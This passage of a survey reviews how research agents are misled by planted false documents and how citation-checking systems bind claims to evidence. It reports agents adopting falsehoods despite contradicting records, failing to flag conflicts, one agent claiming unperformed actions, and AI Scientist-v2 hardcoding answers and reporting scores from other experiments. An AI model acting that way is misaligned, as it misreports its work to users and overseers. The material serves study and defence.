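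### The records and the false document

Each question has one right answer, which the agent has to work out by combining several records because no single record contains it. The team wrote two separate sets of records for each question, either of which is enough to answer it. The records imitate supplier memos, ledgers, compliance logs and staff rosters. Each question has 16 or 17 records on average, mixed into a large collection of unrelated documents.

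An agent faces each question under two conditions. In the clean condition, it can find the records and the unrelated documents. The noisy condition keeps all the records and adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer. The agent can search up to 100 times, and each search returns extracts from five documents.

In one question, the agent must name the supplier whose safety certification was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three March shipments all arrived on time, which is Brindle Components. In the first set of records, a vendor directory gives each supplier a code: V-73 for Brindle Components, V-18 for Orison Fabrication and V-44 for Tern Alloy. Other records give certification expiry dates and each shipment's owner, scheduled arrival and actual arrival. The agent has to join these to the directory to get a name. In the second set, the agent can reach the same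 answer through payment accounts (Brindle's is AC-204) and the times shipments reached the gate.

In the noisy condition, the agent can also find an article in the trade publication ProcurementPulse that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The article praises Orison's punctuality but gives no expiry dates or arrival times.

### Rejecting the false answer and establishing the true one

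A supplier *v* is a correct answer if it meets every part of this test, where ∧ means "and":

$$\text{qualifies}(v) = \text{certified on 31 March} \;\wedge\; \text{exactly three March shipments} \;\wedge\; \text{all three on time}$$

An agent needs much less evidence to reject Orison than to establish that Brindle is the answer. It can reject Orison if it finds one failure, such as a lapsed certification or a late shipment, and the directory entry that shows whose failure it was. To establish Brindle, it needs a valid certification, three punctual deliveries, and some assurance that the search didn't miss a fourth, late shipment. It also has to rule out the other suppliers.

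Suppose the agent finds that one of V-18's shipments arrived late. That rules out Orison, but Brindle and Tern Alloy both remain possible. The agent now has enough evidence to know that the article is wrong, but not enough to name the right supplier with certainty. Rejecting the false answer is necessary for establishing the right one, but not sufficient.

### Results for five models

The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the planted false answer in the noisy condition, counting only questions it answered correctly in the clean condition.

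| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by only about 7 percentage points, but it was already low, and the model still changed its answer on most of the questions it could answer correctly from the records alone. Among the other four models, accuracy with the records alone did not reliably predict resistance to the false document. MiMo and GPT-5.4 did equally well with the records alone, but MiMo almost never answered correctly when the false document was present.

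The switches are too consistent to be ordinary mistakes. Any wrong answer to the ten yes-or-no questions matches the planted one, but in a single run of GPT-5.4, the switching rate was at least 87% on the other questions. The problem also appeared when Nie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 once inside MiroFlow, a separate open-source research agent, where its score fell from 70 to 22. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but nobody appears to have published *DRNoise* scores for them.

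### What GPT-5.4 found before it answered

Nie and colleagues used a single run of GPT-5.4 as the baseline for a closer analysis. In that run, the model answered 81 questions correctly in the clean condition and 12 in the noisy one, slightly below its three-run averages. It switched from the right answer to the false one on 68 questions. The figures below come from this run or from other single runs compared with it.

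In the noisy condition, GPT-5.4's searches returned both the false document and at least one true record for all 100 questions. But it averaged 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain for only 16 questions instead of 45.

The agent probably failed in part because it stopped before completing the chain, but the count of complete chains is a crude measure. In the clean condition, GPT-5.4 gave at least 36 right answers without retrieving a complete chain. It may have combined parts of both sets of records, eliminated the other candidates or guessed. It retrieved a complete chain for 16 of the noisy questions, but still gave the false document's answer to at least 10 of them.

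Nie and colleagues read three of the failed runs closely. They chose these to illustrate different problems, so the cases don't show how common each problem is.

- **Neither answer settled.** The question asked for a code name. GPT-5.4 searched twice, got the same five documents both times, and gave the name from the false document. The records it had seen were compatible with both the true name and the false one. In the clean condition, it had searched four times and answered correctly.
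- **False answer rejected.** The question asked which branch of a company met three conditions, one of which was a battery that was online in June. A record showed that the battery at the branch in the false document was under maintenance. GPT-5.4 named that branch anyway.
- **True answer established.** Another supplier question concerned April deliveries. By the seventh search, the records showed that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that Rook Machining had a shipment due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late arrival again. GPT-5.4 answered Rook Machining.

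In the last case, the agent searched nine times, compared with five in the clean condition, but the extra searching didn't help. An agent can fail by stopping too soon or by not using evidence it already has.

### Changing the instructions, the source and the evidence

Nie and colleagues then varied the noisy condition to see what would help GPT-5.4. The switching rates are shares of the 81 questions it answered correctly in the clean baseline run, except in the last row, where the rate is a share of 100 correct answers.

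| Change to the noisy condition | Correct out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline run) | 12 | 84% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69% |
| Instruction to distrust summaries | 67 | 20% |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 | 21% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 83% |
| True report in place of one set of records | 63 | 36% |
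| All the evidence supplied without searching | 91 | 8% |

The general instruction was to check that the retrieved documents supported the answer, and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. It more than doubled GPT-5.4's score, but most answers were still wrong. The model scored far higher with the instruction to distrust summaries. This included a warning that some documents might be summaries with a ready-made answer, and the model was to follow the records if they conflicted with a summary. The third instruction was to find at least two independent records and to prefer records to summaries.

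Both the more successful instructions reveal how the test works. Someone writing instructions for a real task doesn't know in advance that the summary will be the faulty document. Nie and colleagues therefore treat these results as a sign of what the model can do, not as a defense to deploy. The score of 28 is a better guide to what a general warning achieves.

The claim was no more persuasive when presented as an official audit report than when presented as the trade review. An anonymous forum post was less persuasive, but it still persuaded agents more than half the time. The post was also hedged, so the test can't separate the effect of the weak source from that of the hedging.

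**A direct true report.** In this version, a report with the right answer replaced one of the two sets of records, so the agent could find two ready-made answers that disagreed. The remaining records supported the true one. GPT-5.4 improved to 63, which suggests that much of the false document's effect came from being the only easy answer. The model still switched its answer on 29 of the 81 questions.

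When the team put all the records directly into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly without the false document and 91 correctly with it. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 questions on which it had switched, so it could resolve most of these conflicts.

This result doesn't prove that incomplete searching caused the failures. The prompt contained both chains in full and no unrelated documents, whereas an agent that collects the same records over several searches has to recognize which ones belong together and remember why they matter. The 10 failures with a complete chain suggest that this difficulty is separate from finding the records.

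### A model of stopping too early

Nie and colleagues also analyze early stopping mathematically. In their model, an agent has just seen the false document and needs *m* steps of progress to refute it. For the supplier question, the steps might be finding Orison's code, finding its shipments, and finding one that arrived late. Before each search, the agent stops with probability *s*. If it continues, the search moves it forward one step with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it where it was.

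In each round, then, the agent moves forward with probability (1 − *s*)*p*, stops with probability *s*, or stays put. With unlimited searches, the rounds in which it stays put make no difference, because it simply tries again. The chance that it completes a step before it stops is therefore the first probability divided by the sum of the first two. It has to do this *m* times, so its chance of finding a refutation is:

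$$R = \left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s + (1-s)p}\right)^m$$

If an agent has a 0.2 chance of stopping, a 0.5 chance of progress and three steps to complete, then in each round it moves forward with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and stops with probability 0.2. It therefore completes each step two times out of three, and *R* is (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

With a limit of ten searches, the agent has a 0.29 chance of finding a refutation. Raising the limit adds almost nothing, because the agent has usually stopped on its own by then. Cutting the chance of stopping from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the chance of finding a refutation to about 0.74 when searches are unlimited. Better searches would help less, because even if every search made progress, an agent with a 0.2 chance of stopping would find a refutation only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

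The theorem treats *s* as a maximum and *p* as a minimum, which makes *R* a guaranteed lower limit. An agent that stays within those bounds could do better. It could also find the refutation and ignore it, as in two of the runs described above. If it does so with probability of at most ε, the chance that it gives the false answer is at most:

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)R$$

With ε at 0.1 and *R* at 0.30, the false answer could still appear up to 73% of the time.

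Nie and colleagues didn't estimate these quantities for any real agent. As a rough guide, an agent with a constant 0.18 or so chance of stopping before each search would average 4.5 searches. The 0.2 in the example is therefore plausible, though a real agent's chance of stopping surely depends on what it has just read.

Nie and colleagues also use the model to show how a benchmark without misleading documents can overrate an agent. Their example agent always answers correctly in the clean condition and whenever it sees all the evidence, but it sometimes stops early when it finds a ready-made answer. With a 0.2 chance of stopping at each of three steps, and searches that always make progress, it gives the false answer 49% of the time.

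One remedy is to prevent the agent from deciding for itself when to stop. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) start with a list of the claims that an answer depends on. By default, the agent can stop only when a checking model has matched each claim to a retrieved sentence. Developers can also change when an agent stops through training, for instance by rewarding complete chains.

### When trusting a summary is reasonable

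People often accept the conclusion of a trade publication or an annual report without asking for the ledgers, and they are usually right to, because checking takes time and money. *DRNoise* can't show whether an agent's trust in summaries is reasonable overall, because its summaries are always wrong. None of its conditions pairs a correct summary with faulty records. The closest is the test with a direct true report, where the records agree with the report. An agent that ignored every summary would do well on *DRNoise*, so the score of 67 could come from such an agent or from one that checks.

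The results do allow a rough estimate of how reliable summaries would have to be. Let *G* be the gain in accuracy from a correct summary, and *L* the loss from a false one. Having summaries in the collection helps on balance if the share that are correct is greater than:

$$\frac{L}{L + G}$$

Without a summary, GPT-5.4 answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on average, so a correct summary could add at most 18.3 percentage points. A false one lowered its accuracy by 66.0 points. More than 78% of summaries would therefore have to be correct for them to improve GPT-5.4's accuracy overall. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, the threshold is 95%. Many publications may be that reliable on simple facts, but these thresholds are minimums and apply only to questions that the agent can usually answer from the records.

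*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) includes a test with true claims, which *DRNoise* lacks. The team took questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage and supplemented the collection of passages with short, unsupported claims about the answer. The true and false versions of a claim differed only in the answer. The team tested four small models, including Search-R1, whose developers trained it to search by rewarding correct answers. Eight paraphrased copies of the true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Eight copies of the false claim lowered it to 5–9%.

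These models would do better by trusting the claims even if only about a third of them were true, because the models so rarely found the answer themselves. This supports the objection, at least for weak agents. However, true and false claims cut searching by the same amount. Search-R1 went from 2.5 searches per question to about 1.9 with either kind of claim. It stopped searching because it had found an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

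Whether early stopping is sensible also depends on who controls what the agent sees first. *CAVEAT* (2026) studies shopping agents on sites designed to steer them. It concludes that stopping after a few acceptable products is reasonable if the first results are a fair sample, but risky if the site has chosen them. In one comparison, when a product was more prominent, visits to its page rose from 45 of 60 agent runs to all 60, and purchases rose from none to 48. Web pages compete for attention much as these products do.

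A rule of preferring records to summaries is also too simple, because records can disagree. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, two customer databases, Salesforce and HubSpot, list different amounts for the same deal. The company uses only one of the databases for its forecast, and the agent has to notice evidence of which one, such as a field that names the official system.

An agent that can't check a summary can still report what it says, with attribution or a hedge. In *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how agents use the origins of their evidence, agents may assert what they have verified or seen directly, must attribute what a first-hand source reports, and must hedge what has reached them through an intermediary. By this rule, an agent that had found only the ProcurementPulse article could write that the publication names Orison. *DRNoise* gives no credit for such an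 answer because it accepts only a single name, but the sentence would be accurate and useful in a research report.

The objection therefore justifies quoting a summary that the agent has no reason to doubt. It is much weaker in the two runs where GPT-5.4 had already retrieved a record that contradicted its answer.

### Other tests with a planted falsehood

Agents also go wrong when the truth is easier to find than in *DRNoise*. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles, spread across 77 websites, about invented organizations and events. Several articles support each true claim, while the false claims typically come from one planted article at the top of the first search results. An agent could often have spotted the false claim by noticing that no other article repeated it.

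When the planted article was present, accuracy fell from 65% to 18% for GPT-5 and from 48% to 17% for o3, both older OpenAI models. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. The human sample was small and covered only one of the four invented worlds, but it shows that the questions were solvable. GPT-5 made about 6.5 searches and page requests per question in both conditions, so early stopping can't fully explain its drop in accuracy.

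Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents put too much trust in the top result, but they always placed the false article first, so they couldn't test this. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* varied the position of misleading documents planted in the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. The agents adopted the false conclusion in about 65% of reports whether the documents came near the top, near the bottom or in between.

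Timing mattered far more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 41% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, 44% when they arrived partway through, and 86% when they arrived just before the final write-up. This fits the stopping model, since an agent that has finished searching can no longer find a refutation. A single document raised the average adoption rate from zero to 55%, and four more raised it only to 58%.

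Before the experiment, five models with web search examined every planted document, and the team kept only those that all five recognized as misleading. The agents later ran on three of these models. Those three could reject a document when their only task was to check it, but they often accepted its conclusion during research. Similarly, the models in Zyskind's study rejected most of their own overstatements when asked to check them.

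Adding a check helps to some extent. Without any defense, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing it to verify claims against primary or independent sources cut this to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20% and 58%. With both defenses the range was 15% to 62%, and one model did worse than with either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as confirmation.

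### When the false answer is the agent's own

An answer given earlier in the conversation may also compete with the evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, first recorded wrong answers that open models gave from memory. They then repeated each question with the wrong answer already in the conversation and controlled how much of the right evidence the model received.

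Making the evidence easier to find did little by itself. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of the right documents that the agents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6). Even when the team put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. Nemotron's gain was smaller partly because, in 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit and never gave an answer.

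Pagadala and colleagues also removed the search tool and gave the models identical passages with and without the earlier answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 16 points lower when the conversation contained its own confidently stated wrong answer, and 33 points lower when a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. The passages always contained the right answer, so a failed search can't explain the difference.

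In *EchoSpec*, by contrast, finding the evidence made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested a small model on questions it had answered correctly before they added eight copies of a false claim. The model switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when it retrieved the passage with the right answer, and 70% to 85% when it didn't. Part of this gap may exist because the passage is easier to find for easier questions. But the copies clearly made the passage harder to find. They filled the top of the search results, and the share of runs that retrieved the passage fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

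### Conflicts that agents read but don't report

In all these tests, the researchers know which source is right. In practice, an agent may find two different figures and have no way to choose between them, so the best it can do is report the disagreement. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading scheme for such cases. Under this scheme, sources conflict if they contradict each other on a central fact or give significantly different numbers, but not if one is more detailed or uses different words. An agent fails if it blends conflicting sources into one conclusion without mentioning the conflict.

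In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents report such conflicts. They used 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a company's files before a deal and writes a report on the warning signs. In each set of files, they changed a recurring number in some places but not others, creating 73 conflicts in total. They tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, alone and with helpers. The table shows averages across the three models.

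| Setup | Agents read both figures | Main agent had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Orchestrator may use helpers | 63% | 55% | 24% |
| Orchestrator must use helpers | 69% | 24% | 13% |

A single agent that had read both figures mentioned the conflict at most a third of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, read both figures for 70% of the conflicts and flagged 16%. The agents had been asked to look for warning signs, and the files contained no tempting shortcut, so agents can miss conflicts even without a persuasive summary. The two figures may have been many pages apart, and an agent that never compares them has no reason to think either is wrong.

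Dividing the work made conflicting figures harder to compare. When the orchestrator had to rely on helpers, the helpers together read more of the conflicting pairs, but they passed on both figures for only 35% of the pairs they read. Each helper saw only its own part of the files, where a figure could look unremarkable. If one helper read both figures, the final report flagged the conflict 34% of the time, compared with 23% for a single agent on the same conflicts. If different helpers read them, the rate was 10%, compared with 19% for a single agent.

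Results were best when the orchestrator could both use helpers and read the files itself. This advantage is less certain than the losses between helpers and orchestrator. The two GPT models used helpers in fewer than half of these runs, and their helpers reported both figures for only one conflict in 146, so delegation is unlikely to explain their improvement. The improvement may be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues ran each setup only twice per model and conflicts from the same set of files aren't independent.

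## Systems that tie each claim to a checked source

An agent that is only told to verify its claims can stop checking at any time, and the tests above show that agents often stop too soon or ignore what they find. Several groups have made the check a separate step that the agent can't skip. Their designs differ mainly in whether the check happens after the agent writes the report, during the writing, or before the system accepts a claim. An early check can keep a bad claim from shaping the rest of the report, but someone first has to define what counts as evidence for a claim.

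### Adding citations to a finished report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the research feature of its Claude models. A lead agent plans the work and sends out subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. Once the lead agent has enough material, the system passes all the findings to another agent, CitationAgent, which goes through the documents and the report to find specific locations for citations.

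CitationAgent adds sources to finished sentences, so it can attach a matching page to a sentence that the lead agent wrote from memory. This design doesn't guarantee that every claim is properly attributed, although Anthropic says it does. The system would also need to delete or rewrite sentences that no document supports, but Anthropic doesn't describe a step that does this. The program that Rao and colleagues wrote to catch made-up web addresses also works on finished text, and it can't fix an unsupported claim either.

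A citation agent can also accurately cite a bad source. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of the agents favored content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic addressed this before the citation step by adding advice on source quality to the agents' prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report token use separately for the citation step. The whole multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's evaluation criteria include whether cited sources match the claims, but it published only an overall result, in which the system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. That test used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

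Anthropic also sells developers a feature called Citations. One customer, the financial software company Endex, credits it with cutting "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. This figure comes from a testimonial and combines two different problems.

### Retrieving and revising during the writing

A system that checks its draft while writing can still look for better evidence. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) introduces OpenScholar, which the nonprofit research institute built with the University of Washington to answer questions about the scientific literature. *Nature* published the paper on it in February 2026. OpenScholar searches the text of 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. It then criticizes its own draft in plain language, retrieves more papers and revises. Ai2 says each round is meant to improve the answer and fill gaps in the citations.

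OpenScholar's fixed collection of papers is itself a safeguard. In the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), lead author Akari Asai says an early version that used Google's search data might cite papers that weren't the most relevant, rely on a single paper or pick up a random blog post.

A system that uses only papers as sources can still rely on wrong ones. OpenScholar's collection is an updated version of peS2o, in which an earlier search found thousands of retracted papers. Ai2's ScholarQA, which grew out of OpenScholar, did badly in *MIT Technology Review*'s retraction test. If a draft accurately repeats a retracted paper, a critic won't find the problem unless it checks for the retraction.

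The critic is also the same model as the writer, so it may misread a passage in the same way. Each round of criticism requires more searching and writing. The system can't cite papers that are behind a paywall or too new for its collection, which ends in October 2024 in the version Ai2 describes.

The university reports that OpenScholar cites sources as accurately as human experts. According to Nature Asia (2026), the system's answers were more helpful than those of expert annotators about 50% to 70% of the time, though a helpful answer can still contain unsupported claims. OpenScholar's developers warn that such systems can't fully automate synthesizing the literature.

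The errors that remain in systems of this type tend to be subtle. STORM, an academic forerunner of commercial research agents, reached about 85% on both citation recall and citation precision, according to a summary by Rao and colleagues. Its errors came mainly from inaccurate paraphrases and from connections between facts that the sources didn't make, and few came from invented sources.

### Filing each claim with a type and a location

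A stricter system uses a claim only after the claim has passed a check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Sauron. Sauron grades other agents' work and doesn't write reports itself, but a research agent could apply the same procedure to its own claims.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The grader has a list of 30 criteria and has to find the evidence for each in the saved files or the agent's log. It does so in five steps:

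1. A model called the investigator searches the files and the log, and proposes a claim. It files the claim with an evidence type and a location. For the claim that the savings goal is $20,000, the type is a stored value and the location is the goal's entry in the budget data.
2. A program retrieves the content at that location. If it can't, it rejects the claim. This happens to the claim that the agent emailed the report.
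3. If the claim is about an exact value, the program compares it mechanically with the stored one.
4. If the claim needs interpretation, it goes to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited content. This checker doesn't see the investigator's reasoning, which might bias it.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict on the criterion, and the system accepts it only if claims that have passed the check support it.

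One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. The total is $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data. Both figures pass the check as claims, but the criterion fails because they differ. Sauron saves the evidence with each verdict and keeps rejected claims along with the reasons for rejecting them.

The wrong date for the closure of the Amazon investigation shows why the location matters. The CMA's web page gives February 2024 as the date of a trustee's approval, not of the closure. Sauron accepts a mechanical match only when the claim states exactly the fact the program tested. If a claim about the closure pointed to the trustee's entry, it would go to the checker, which would detect that the passage is about something else.

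#### How well it works

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria that people had also graded, taken from 100 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 as a personal assistant. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron identified unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the next best grader. Grading the full set cost about $298 with Sauron, or 12 cents per criterion, and $388 with Gandalf.

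In a second test, the team planted failures in some runs, such as the agent claiming to have done something it never did. Sauron caught 97% of them and raised a false alarm on 2% of matching runs without the failure. The best of the other graders, which received the entire log as text, caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

The claim checks explain only a small part of this success. Switching them off lowered the F1 score by 0.03 and the cost by 40%, while cutting off access to the agent's log lowered the score by 0.15. That loss was larger partly because the test set included failures that only the log could reveal, but a grader clearly has to see the right records before careful checking can help. The mechanical comparisons make results on exact values reproducible, but they didn't improve accuracy because the checking model handled those values just as well.

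#### What it can miss

Hiding the investigator's reasoning from the checker removes one source of bias, but both run on the same model and may misunderstand a passage in the same way. The checker also gets only the beginning and end of any cited content longer than 12,000 characters, so it could miss a qualification in the middle. For free text, the mechanical check accepts any stored value that contains the expected words, so a stored "not approved" might pass as "approved".

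Claims about a whole set are a particular problem because evidence about some members can be mistaken for evidence about all of them. When Sauron judges eight or more criteria together, it makes an extra model call for criteria with words such as "every" or "none" to check whether the evidence covers the full set. This check also depends on a model's judgment.

Sauron treats the files and the log as the truth, which is reasonable for grading an assistant but not for research on the web. In the *DRNoise* supplier question, an agent could cite the ProcurementPulse article for the claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions. The claim would pass because the article states it, whether or not it is true.

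### Fixing the rules before the evidence comes in

A conclusion can also fail because a necessary fact is missing, even when every fact behind it has a good source. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) deals with this by writing down what each conclusion requires before any checking starts.

In their example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if the report has a description and also meets one of two further requirements. It can have a severity rating together with an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or it can link to a published security advisory. Khosravi and Huo call each sufficient combination an evidence route. PRIME then works as follows:

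- **Ledger:** A program separate from the agent records each condition as true, false or unknown, based on the checks that the agent has actually run.
- **Gate:** The program refuses any conclusion unless the ledger shows that every condition on at least one route to it, or to a stronger conclusion, holds.
- **Guidance:** The program tells the agent which unchecked conditions could still justify the strongest conclusion within reach.
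- **Completion:** If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

If the agent finds a description and a severity rating but no curator's review, the first route fails and the gate blocks acceptance for now. PRIME then directs the agent to try the second route by looking for a link to a published advisory.

The same approach would suit the supplier question. If the checks could read only the records, the gate would reject Orison, because the article's praise establishes none of the required conditions. It would also reject Brindle Components until the agent had established all of them, so the agent couldn't just rule out Orison and guess Brindle.

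#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the agent can't report a conclusion the ledger doesn't justify, whatever model or prompt it uses. If the program that keeps the ledger and writes out the answer works correctly, a false conclusion can come only from a bad rule or a bad check result:

$$P(\text{false conclusion}) \le P(\text{rules wrong}) + P(\text{check result wrong})$$

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and could make up to 20 requests. The score gives more credit for stronger conclusions and none for unsupported ones.

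| System | Unsupported conclusions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the rules and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate only | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

The agent that saw the rules made more unsupported claims than the one that didn't, partly because it gave an answer far more often. Still, 67 of its conclusions went against its own ledger, which recorded a failed check on every route. This resembles the *DRNoise* runs in which GPT-5.4 retrieved a record that contradicted its answer and gave the answer anyway.

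The zeros were guaranteed because the gate uses the same rules as the scoring and the checks read exact values from the records, which made an unsupported conclusion impossible. The scores are more informative. They show that with the gate alone, the agent often settled for a weaker conclusion than the records supported. Completion raised the score to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

To finish, PRIME needs enough budget to recover from pursuing the wrong conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, two checks would establish the strongest true conclusion, but PRIME needs five because it first pursues a stronger one that is false.

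#### When the judgments or the rules are wrong

The guarantee is much weaker when a model has to interpret text. On 240 tasks that included some checks of this kind, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions 4.6% of the time, about as often as the agent without a gate (4.2%). Around 10% of the judgments it had accepted into the ledger were wrong. Requiring a second, matching judgment cut unsupported conclusions to 0.8%, but added about 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the score. Both judgments came from the same model, so the second is unlikely to catch a misreading the model makes consistently.

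Rules can also leave out part of the source. Khosravi and Huo had a model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into a set of rules, then compared the conclusions drawn from those rules with an independent tracker's. A script that applied the rules to 1,999 trials reached 70 conclusions that were stronger than the tracker's. In 55 of those cases, the trial's sponsor had filed a certification, which can extend the deadline under the regulation. The rules omitted this exception, so the script could apply them correctly and still wrongly conclude that results were due or late.

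An AI coding assistant wrote a second set of rules, which agreed with the tracker on 98.5% of the trials it classified. But it classified only 26% of the trials, compared with 92% for the first set.

This trade-off would be worse in open-ended research. PRIME needs a list of possible conclusions and the conditions for each before the work starts, which is practical for a compliance review but rarely for a report on the causes of a recession. An agent could write rules for a few important claims as they came up, but it would have to finalize them before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, it could adjust the rules to fit what it found.

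### A chain of evidence for a whole paper

Google has applied similar ideas to complete scientific papers. In this field, an agent often runs its own experiments as well as reading about other people's, so many of its claims rest on its own logs and code. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to lead back through recorded links to a source. The kind of source depends on the claim:

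- A citation needs a real publication whose content is consistent with the description of it.
- A number needs a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment log.
- A description of a method needs code that carries out that method.
- A conclusion needs supporting claims from which it follows.

*Science One Framework*, a post on Google's research blog (Meng and Pfister, 2026), divides the standard into completeness and correctness. Completeness means that every claim has a recorded chain. A system can achieve this without correctness, which means that each chain supports its claim.

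Google built ScientistOne to meet the standard. It starts from a few papers and follows their references and citations through the scholarly database Semantic Scholar, which yields 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A model scores each candidate for relevance, and the system reads about 100 papers in full. Every reference comes from a database record, so the system doesn't need to recall any from memory.

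After running its experiments, the system drafts the paper as a list of claims, each with a tag that points to a log line, a score or a reference. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score is right, while a model looks for exaggerations and contradictions. The system drops or weakens claims that fail, then turns the list into prose. Since paraphrasing can introduce new errors, a component called the Claim Verifier checks the finished text against the evidence again.

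Other systems do parts of this. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a system that uses fixed rules to check an agent's claims about experiments against the records of those experiments. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) presents XCIENTIST, which stores source passages in a graph that the agent consults when it plans experiments. If the evidence about one component of a method is weak, XCIENTIST can try to repair it or limit the conclusion to the method as a whole.

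### The four audit checks

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that works on papers from any system, as long as the code is available:

- **Score verification:** run the submitted code again and compare the result with the score in the paper.
- **Specification violation:** have several judge models look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by hardcoding answers.
- **Reference verification:** look up every reference in scholarly databases.
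- **Method–code alignment:** have judge models compare the method in the paper with the code.

They applied it to 75 papers on five problems in computer systems, such as how to route data cheaply between cloud providers. Five research systems each wrote 15 of the papers using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced. The score check leaves out one problem because its scores depend on the hardware, so it covers only 12 papers per system.

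| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

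AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, was a poor fit for these problems. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule-breaking or method descriptions, but its scores are still comparable. In four of its seven failures, the paper reported a number from a different experiment than the one whose code the system submitted. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted solution had scored 22.79. Both numbers were in the logs, so a check that only searched the logs for the reported number would have passed it.

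#### References that exist

The results are good evidence that retrieving references keeps systems from inventing them. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, which wrote references from memory, had by far the highest rates of invented ones. AI Scientist-v2, like ScientistOne, had none because it retrieved its references from a database. Retrieval alone seems to be enough, without the rest of ScientistOne's system. AutoResearchClaw's three errors were the same entry repeated in three papers. The entry cited a real paper under a wrong title, which came from a hand-compiled list.

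The audit may have covered fewer than half of ScientistOne's references. It covers 337, but elsewhere the paper gives an average of 55 bibliography entries for each ScientistOne paper, which would make about 830 in total. Merging duplicates can't explain the difference, because the audit counted AutoResearchClaw's repeated entry three times. The difference doesn't cast much doubt on the zero, since all the references came from the same database.

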